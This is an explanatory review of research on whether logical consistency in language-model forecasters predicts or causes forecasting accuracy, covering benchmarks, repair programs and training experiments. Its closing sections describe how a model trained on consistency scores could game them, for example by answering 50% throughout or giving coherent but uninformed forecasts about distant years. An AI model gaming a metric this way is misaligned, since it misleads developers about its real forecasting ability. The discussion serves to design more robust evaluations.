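In Paleka and colleagues' study, the questions in the tuples also overlap with those used to measure accuracy, but the guaranteed part of the link between consistency and accuracy is probably smaller. When the probabilities for a question and its negation add up to 110%, repairing the contradiction is certain to improve the average Brier score by 0.0025. By comparison, the forecasters' Brier scores on the website questions ranged from about 0.17 to 0.23, a gap of 0.06.

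#### Agents that search the web

In 2026, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tested nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The agents searched a saved copy of the web from before each outcome was known. FutureSearch measured inconsistency by how much its reviewing model changed the forecasts.

The rank correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.85. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, with an average revision of 0.96 percentage points per question, and also the most accurate. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 was the least consistent, at 2.04 points, and the least accurate.

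The result depends heavily on those two agents. Without them, the rank correlation among the remaining seven is only 0.68, a value that could be due to chance. Opus 5's position is also less certain than the others, because its training data runs to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch checked for leaked outcomes in several ways and found none.

The consistency measure separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier scores separated 22. FutureSearch presents this as an advantage, since a tester can distinguish more agents without waiting for outcomes. But a measure can reliably separate two agents and still rank them in the wrong order. If the Brier scores don't separate a pair, a tester can't use them to check how the consistency measure ranked it.

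The correlation could also arise because the reviewing model uses common sense about the world as well as logic, so it may revise a forecast for being implausible rather than inconsistent. The size of its revisions would then partly measure how much an agent's forecasts differ from those of another capable forecaster, the reviewing model. That difference might be a useful guide to accuracy, but it would not be evidence about logical consistency.

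### Evidence from human forecasters

Psychologists had already asked the same question about people. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) describe several studies from the 1980s and 1990s that found no consistent relationship between coherence and accuracy. They argue that those studies had too few participants and scored coherence differently from accuracy. The accuracy score squared each error, so all errors counted, while the coherence score averaged errors without squaring them, so probabilities that summed to too much canceled out others that summed to too little.

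More recent studies have found a relationship between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues cite one on baseball predictions and another in which superforecasters did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025), which developed a questionnaire to test how well people apply the rules of probability, such as those for "and", "or" and negation. People with higher scores made more accurate forecasts in three tournaments with prizes or other incentives. Scores also predicted accuracy better than every other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected.

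Because the questionnaire is separate from the forecasts, an error in a forecast can't affect both scores, as it can in the studies of language models. But the general-ability explanation applies to people too, since those who reason well may both do well on a probability questionnaire and make good forecasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a tournament on world events.

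#### Giving coherent people more weight

Researchers have also used coherence to combine forecasts from a group. They measure how far each person's answers are from the nearest coherent set, then give the more coherent people more weight in the average. If *d* is one person's distance and *D* is the largest distance in the group, one formula for the weight is:

((D − d)/D)^β

The exponent β controls how strongly the formula favors coherent people. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30%, and their distances from coherence are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The plain average is 57%. With β = 1, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weighted average is 73%. With β = 10, the second person's weight falls to about 0.001, so the weighted average is almost exactly 80%.

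This formula comes from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013). According to Collins and colleagues, 58 students in that paper's experiments gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was.

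Collins and colleagues reanalyzed this data together with a much larger set of statistical reasoning problems, and found that coherence weighting improved accuracy on both. They suggest a different reason for each. On the statistical problems, the right answer follows from the rules of probability, so breaking those rules directly causes errors. On the factual questions, a person who knows the answer finds it easy to give compatible probabilities, so coherence is a sign of knowledge. Forecasting is more like the factual questions, since no one can work out who will win an election by logic alone.

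*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* also tested weighting, using nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to people who seemed more credible made the combined forecasts more accurate than weighting everyone equally.

Collins and colleagues found, however, that strongly favoring the most coherent people sometimes made the combined answer worse. Weighting by coherence also helped less when the question format made coherence trivial. It may likewise help less with language models that receive all the related questions in one query, since almost any model can make probabilities add up when they are listed together.

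### What a tester can use consistency for

#### Comparing different models

Using consistency to judge which models forecast better is the use with the best support. The three studies of language models cover different years, subjects and measures of consistency, and each has a weakness that the others partly avoid. Paleka and colleagues used logical checks on realistic questions, but the models they tested are old. Andrews and Sarkar tested recent models with no badly written questions, but only on stock returns. FutureSearch tested recent agents on realistic questions, but relied on a reviewing model's judgment.

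Judging by the studies, a model that contradicts itself far more than another is probably the worse forecaster, but a small difference in consistency scores is little help in choosing between two models.

#### Comparing versions of one model

Developers often need to know whether a new prompt, tool or round of training has improved a forecaster. The differences are usually small, and FutureSearch points out that the number of questions needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions to detect. A consistency score would be very useful if it could replace those questions.

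There is limited evidence that more consistent models forecast better. On their website, Paleka and colleagues include results for five models tested both with and without reasoning, but they do not report whether the more consistent version of each model was also more accurate.

They also made 16 altered versions of GPT-4o-mini that adjusted their forecasts to fit their answers to related questions. Across the original and these versions, the arbitrage score for all ten checks had a correlation of 0.84 with the Brier score on news questions. For the negation check alone, the correlation was −0.87, so a developer who chose among them by that check alone would have tended to pick the less accurate versions.

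The 0.84 is encouraging, but the 16 versions come from four kinds of alteration, each applied at four strengths. They are so far from independent, and the result may not apply to other ways of changing a model.

#### Choosing which forecasts to trust

If a model gives consistent answers about an election and contradictory answers about a war, a correlation between consistency and accuracy across models does not justify trusting its election forecast more than its war forecast. Better models could be more consistent overall even if each model's consistent forecasts were no more accurate than its inconsistent ones.

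Paleka and colleagues outline a way to test whether more consistent forecasts are more accurate, but they report no results from it. The tester starts with one question, has a model write several related ones, and averages the violations across all the tuples that contain the original question. The tester can do this for many questions and compare each average with the squared error of the forecast on the original question.

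A test of whether consistency predicts accuracy would need to account for how easy each question is. If a model gives a nearly impossible event 1% and a closely related one 2%, its contradictions and errors will both be small in percentage points. Questions about close elections allow larger contradictions and errors. Without this adjustment, consistency would appear to predict accuracy even if it only distinguished easy questions from hard ones.

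Research on people offers some indirect evidence. Collins and colleagues distinguished a person's incoherence on the question being judged from their average incoherence on other questions. They found that coherence on one task predicted accuracy on others only to a limited extent. Coherence may therefore be partly a sign that a person knows about a particular subject, which would make it useful for judging individual forecasts. This result may not hold for language models.

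In a 2023 study cited by Paleka and colleagues, Raj and colleagues found little or no correlation between models' truthfulness and the consistency of their answers to paraphrased factual questions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular false belief can repeat it however the question is worded. It could do the same with a widely shared but mistaken expectation about the future.

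### Stronger models and longer horizons

Paleka and colleagues suggest that their finding may extend to better forecasters and more distant events, but they acknowledge that they tested too few forecasters to be sure.

The two studies from 2026 give some evidence that the relationship between consistency and accuracy persisted in stronger models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5, although they measured consistency differently and did not repeat the ten checks. FutureSearch considers simple logical checks useful only for finding very bad forecasters, and reports that the best current agents rarely fail them outright. If every model passes, the checks can't rank them. But Andrews and Sarkar still found large differences when they asked recent models about each event separately, so the usefulness of simple checks probably depends on how the questions are asked.

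There is no comparable evidence for long-range forecasts. The outcomes in all three studies were known within a day, a few weeks or a few months. Backtesting can't easily provide the missing evidence, because grading a ten-year forecast today would require a model that knew nothing about the past ten years. FutureSearch argues that nothing in its method favors questions about the next 30 days over questions about the next 30 years. The score can be calculated the same way for both, but the three studies don't show whether it predicts accuracy equally well for both.

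Even if more consistent models forecast better over a few weeks, they might not over ten years. A model can forecast well a few weeks ahead by knowing the current situation and expecting little to change. To forecast ten years ahead, it has to judge how often such situations change. A model could be good at the first task and poor at the second, even if its answers were equally consistent in both.

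The existing comparisons also depend on how well test scores reflect real forecasting ability. Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue that test performance is hard to extrapolate to the real world. If a model's Brier score on past questions is a poor guide to how it will forecast new ones, then a correlation between consistency and that score is weak evidence that more consistent models will forecast new questions better.

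Paleka and colleagues' 2028 benchmark could provide a first test of whether consistency predicts accuracy more than three years ahead. Its 900 base questions will all have resolved by January 2028. The Llama 3.1 models are weak by current standards, but their weights are public and they contain no information about events after their training. A tester could measure their consistency on the benchmark now and compare it with their Brier scores in just over a year.

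## Whether making forecasts consistent makes them accurate

More capable models may be better at both logic and prediction, so a correlation between consistency and accuracy across models can't show that consistency improves forecasts. A stronger test is to make one model more consistent, leave its knowledge unchanged, and see whether its accuracy improves. If it doesn't, a developer can raise the consistency score without making the forecasts better.

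The dominance theorem guarantees only a better total score across the related questions. A user usually wants the answer to just one of them, and the theorem doesn't show that making the forecasts consistent will make that answer more accurate.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues ran this kind of test with a program they call ArbitrageForecaster, which repairs an existing forecaster's answers. For each question, the program takes four steps:

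1. It writes the related questions needed for a chosen consistency check.
2. It puts each question to the original forecaster separately.
3. It calculates the repaired probabilities, which are the consistent prices at which the trader in the arbitrage metric stops.
4. It returns the repaired probability for the original question.

Suppose the forecaster gives an event 70% and its negation 50%. The second answer implies a 50% chance of the event, so the program returns the log-odds average of 70% and 50%, which is about 60%.

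The program can also make several repairs in a row. Each repair draws on more questions, so the program gives the resulting answer more weight in the next repair. After a negation repair, for example, that answer counts twice as much as the answer to a new paraphrase.

#### Why one repair is not enough

The repaired answers can still contradict each other, even on the check that the program repairs. Suppose the forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. For the original question, the program averages 50% and 60% and returns about 55%. For the first paraphrase, it averages 60% and 70% and returns about 65%. The two answers are still 10 points apart because each is an average over a different pair of questions.

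Repeating the process can close the gap. The program treats the repaired forecaster as a new original and repairs its answers again. A second round averages 55% and 65%, so the original question now gets about 60%. If *a*ᵢ is the log-odds of the forecaster's answer to the *i*th successive paraphrase, with *a*₀ for the original question, the log-odds after *r* rounds are:

(1/2^r) × Σᵢ C(r, i) aᵢ

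Here C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *r*. After four rounds, the original wording has a weight of 1/16. Paleka and colleagues prove that the contradiction shrinks to zero if the answers to successive paraphrases converge to a value strictly between 0% and 100%.

They expected negation to be easier to repair because the negation of a negation is nearly the original question. The program therefore uses nearly the same pair of questions for both answers.

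#### Cost

Adjusting a forecast for consistency on all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model per question, 21 for forecasts and 28 to write the related questions. Each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49, so four rounds take about 5.8 million (49⁴). The researchers estimated that with GPT-4o-mini, one round would cost about 2 cents per question and four rounds would cost $2,500.

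Repeating the conditional checks would also create questions of the form "P given (Q given R)", which have no meaning in probability theory. The researchers therefore tested only four kinds of repair: negation, paraphrase, both in turn, and expected evidence. They ran up to four rounds of each. For expected evidence, each round applied the check to a new related question instead of repairing the previous round's forecaster again.

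### Results for GPT-4o-mini

The table shows average arbitrage scores and Brier scores on news questions after four rounds. Lower is better in every column.

| Repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
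| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair made the model more consistent on the check it targeted. The negation repair reduced negation violations by almost 90%, but it more than doubled violations of the conditional check and raised the failure rate on the "and" check from 20% to 65%. It also made the forecasts less accurate, while the paraphrase and expected evidence repairs made them more accurate.

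Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on checks the repairs did not target. That is fair for repairs in general, but accuracy depended on the kind of repair. Of the 16 repaired versions, the eight with only a paraphrase or expected evidence repair were all more accurate than the original model, and the eight with a negation repair were all less accurate.

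The expected evidence repair also reduced the average violation on all ten checks after every round, so its benefits extended to checks it did not target. The researchers had predicted this but did not consider the evidence clear. However, the share of failed negation checks rose from 43% to 53%. The researchers give no margins of error, and the four versions of each repair are too similar to count as independent tests.

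Except with the combined repair, most of the change in accuracy came in the first round:

| Repair | Original Brier score | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.185 | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.173 |

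Between the first and fourth rounds of the paraphrase repair, paraphrase violations fell from 0.006 to 0.002, but the Brier score hardly changed. With the combined repair, forecasts became less accurate in every round even as violations of both target checks kept falling. These further rounds should have improved accuracy if consistency itself made forecasts accurate.

### Averaging as an explanation

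The gains may come from combining several answers rather than from making them consistent. Let *a* and *b* be two answers to the same question and *o* the outcome, 1 or 0. The squared error of their average is:

((a + b)/2 − o)² = ½(a − o)² + ½(b − o)² − ¼(a − b)²

The average is therefore at least as good as the two answers are on average, and its advantage grows the more they disagree. But the average can be worse than the first answer if the second is much less accurate. ArbitrageForecaster averages log-odds instead of probabilities, but the result is usually similar.

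This could explain why the negation repair made the forecasts less accurate. The squared difference between the two answers can't exceed their arbitrage score, which averaged 0.036 for negation, so the last term in the formula is at most 0.009. For one round to raise the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204, the answers to the negated questions must have had a Brier score of roughly 0.22 to 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This estimate assumes that the model contradicted itself about as much on the questions used to measure accuracy as on those used to measure consistency.

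Other models may handle negated questions better. In the Prophet Arena experiment, averaging in the answers to negated questions improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score.

For paraphrases, the average arbitrage score was 0.013, so the last term is at most about 0.003. If both wordings produced equally accurate answers, averaging should have lowered the Brier score from 0.185 to about 0.182, but the score fell to 0.176. The rest of the improvement could be due to chance, the use of log-odds, or the rewritten questions being clearer.

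The expected evidence repair also adds a second estimate. Suppose the forecaster gives a bill a 40% chance of passing and the governing party a 50% chance of winning a by-election. It gives the bill a 60% chance of passing if the party wins and a 40% chance if it loses. The answers involving the by-election imply a 50% chance that the bill passes, so the repair raises the direct answer. The repaired forecast then reflects the effect of the by-election, which the direct answer may have left out.

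To test whether the repair itself helps, researchers would need to compare it with a plain average of the same number of answers. Paleka and colleagues also suggest comparing the expected evidence repair with a model that thinks about the related questions before it answers. Without these comparisons, the results show that some ways of combining answers help, but not that they help by making the forecasts consistent.

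#### Reconciling forecasts in practice

Forecasting systems can also reconcile different answers by judgment. *Revealed Rationality* cites as an example the AIA Forecaster (Alur and colleagues, 2025), in which a supervisor agent reconciles differing forecasts of the same event.

A supervisor could do better than an average of the forecasts. If one forecast is 20% and another is 70% because only the second takes account of a court ruling from that morning, the right answer may be close to 70%, whereas averaging the log-odds gives 43%. But a supervisor could also favor a weaker argument because it is more persuasive.

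Reconciling forecasts of a single event also doesn't make them consistent with forecasts of other events. If the system handled the questions separately, it could settle on a 60% chance of winning for each of two rival candidates.

### Training on outcomes

Chandak, Goel and colleagues tested the reverse in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They trained Qwen3-8B to be more accurate and checked whether it also became more consistent.

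They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as which country would host the COP30 climate summit. For each question, the model gave its best guess and a probability, *q*, that the guess was right. It earned one point for a correct guess, plus a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

1 − (1 − q)², if the guess was right

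−q², if the guess was wrong

The researchers also trained it on about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, scored with the ordinary Brier score. Nothing in the training rewarded consistency.

The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, was more accurate and better calibrated than the original on news questions from May to August 2025. It also did better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the researchers' version of the Brier score.

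It also became somewhat more consistent. On Paleka and colleagues' 2028 benchmark, its average arbitrage score fell by 15% and its average frequentist score by 4%. The paper's main text gives reductions of 44% and 19%, but these don't match its detailed results. The researchers' online summary, *OpenForecaster*, gives the smaller figures.

| Check | Arbitrage score before | Arbitrage score after | Change | Change in frequentist score |
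|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| And-or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
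| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |

Violations of the "and" and consequence checks fell most, while violations of the negation check got much worse. One possible reason is that the model learned to give lower probabilities. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered only about 19% of one set of news questions correctly, so it could improve its score by being less confident. In one example, it was asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff. It was wrong before and after training, but the probability it gave its answer fell from 85% to 30%.

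If this habit also made the model's answers to yes-or-no questions too low, the model would do better on some checks and worse on others. Low answers usually pass the "and" check, but low answers to a question and its negation add up to less than 100%. The published averages don't show whether the model's answers were too low, so this explanation is only a guess.

The two conditional checks were the most reliable indicators of accuracy across models, but they changed little after training. A developer who used them to compare the two versions would have seen little sign that the model had become a better forecaster. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that more accurate models become more consistent, and it shows that a single check can be misleading when comparing two versions of a model.

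### Training for consistency

Developers could also reward a model directly for consistency. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes generating events with known logical relationships, asking a model for their probabilities, and penalizing it by the Dutch-book profit its answers allow. The penalty doesn't depend on how the events turn out, so the questions could be about invented events or the distant future. The developer could also describe the same events in several ways, so that the penalty covers contradictions between wordings.

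Because the profit changes gradually with the answers, training could reward small improvements as well as perfect coherence. Andrews and Sarkar add that linear programming gives an exact score for a whole set of answers, which may make training less noisy than training on a second model's estimate of quality. They hope such training would teach a model to think through related events even when a user asks about only one, but neither paper tests the idea.

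Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model to imitate ArbitrageForecaster's answers, much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned by imitating the moves it found through search. The trained model could then give repaired answers without thousands of extra calls. Judging by their own results, however, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained to imitate the negation repair would probably forecast worse.

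*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for rewarding consistency. A model can earn rewards without reasoning properly. On a yes-or-no question, for example, it can guess the right answer despite a bad argument, and training then reinforces the argument. The paper proposes additional rewards for consistent reasoning and for answering questions related to the main one. A model that predicted an election correctly for a bad reason might then lose points on questions about turnout or individual states.

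Pres and colleagues argue more generally for training a model on the relationships between its answers instead of judging each answer separately. They apply this to what a model says about itself as well as to facts. For example, a model that says it would refuse a certain request should refuse it when asked.

The available training results are mixed. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Betz and Richardson (2023) made language models more coherent by training them on their own outputs, but those models had learned from synthetic data. Kim and colleagues reduced drift in a model's repeated answers, but the model's calibration improved on one set of questions and worsened on another. In Dragonevskiy's experiment, half the runs ended in uninformative answers.

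Qiu and colleagues (2026) had more success training models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule correctly. *Revealed Rationality* reports that the improvement carried over to new tasks. But the models learned from examples of good predictions, so this doesn't show that penalizing contradictions would have the same effect. None of these results shows that training on consistency checks makes forecasts of world events more accurate.

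### When the score becomes the target

Once developers train a model to improve its consistency score, the score becomes weaker evidence of accuracy. Consistency in other models may reflect knowledge or general ability, but a model trained on the score can improve it in ways that require no knowledge of the events. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

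Choosing a prompt by its consistency score creates a milder version of the same problem. A developer who tries a hundred prompts and keeps the one with the most consistent answers may have chosen a prompt that produces cautious answers rather than accurate ones.

#### Held-out checks

A developer could train on some checks and test on others. This would have exposed the problem with the negation repair, which more than doubled violations of the conditional check.

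But held-out checks can also be misleading. The paraphrase repair made GPT-4o-mini more accurate but increased its conditional violations from 0.062 to 0.071. Training on outcomes made Qwen3-8B more accurate but less consistent on negation. In both cases, a developer who relied only on the check that got worse would have rejected the more accurate forecaster. Using several held-out checks reduces this risk, but a forecaster that spreads its probability evenly over all combinations of outcomes still passes them all.

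#### Random sampling

Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing a few checks at random for each training question. This would take less compute than running all ten, and the model could not do well by learning to pass only one check.

Random sampling makes training on many checks practical, but it doesn't make the checks harder to exploit. The expected penalty is still the average over all ten checks, and o1-mini would do better on that average if it answered 50% to every question.

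#### An adversary

Paleka and colleagues and *Revealed Rationality* both suggest having a second model look for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself. If the first model always answered 50%, the second could keep choosing the "but" and conditional checks, which such a forecaster fails every time. The second model could also change its questions as the first improved, so memorizing a fixed set would not help.

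However, rewarding the adversary for every failure could encourage it to write faulty questions, such as a supposed negation with a different deadline from the original question. The forecaster would then lose points for answering correctly. Building the questions from events with known logical relationships would prevent this. Even then, the adversary could not expose a coherent but uninformed forecaster, because there would be no contradiction to find.

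#### Outcome scores

The most direct remedy is to reward accuracy as well. A developer could train the model to minimize:

Brier score + λ × Dutch-book profit

The number λ is the weight given to consistency. Suppose an informed forecaster has a Brier score of 0.18 and a Dutch-book profit of 0.03, while one that always gives coherent but uninformed answers has a Brier score of 0.25 and no profit. With λ = 1, the informed forecaster has the better (lower) total, 0.21 against 0.25. With λ = 3, its total rises to 0.27, so training would favor the uninformed one. The developer has to keep λ low enough that a forecaster can never improve its total by giving up information, and can check this by measuring accuracy on resolved questions not used in training.

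Outcome scores can protect only against problems that show up on questions with known answers. Consistency training would be most useful for questions about distant years, where the Brier score can't be part of the reward because the outcomes aren't yet known. A model could learn to give informed forecasts about next month and coherent but uninformative ones about 2040, and still score well on accuracy for recent events and consistency for distant ones.
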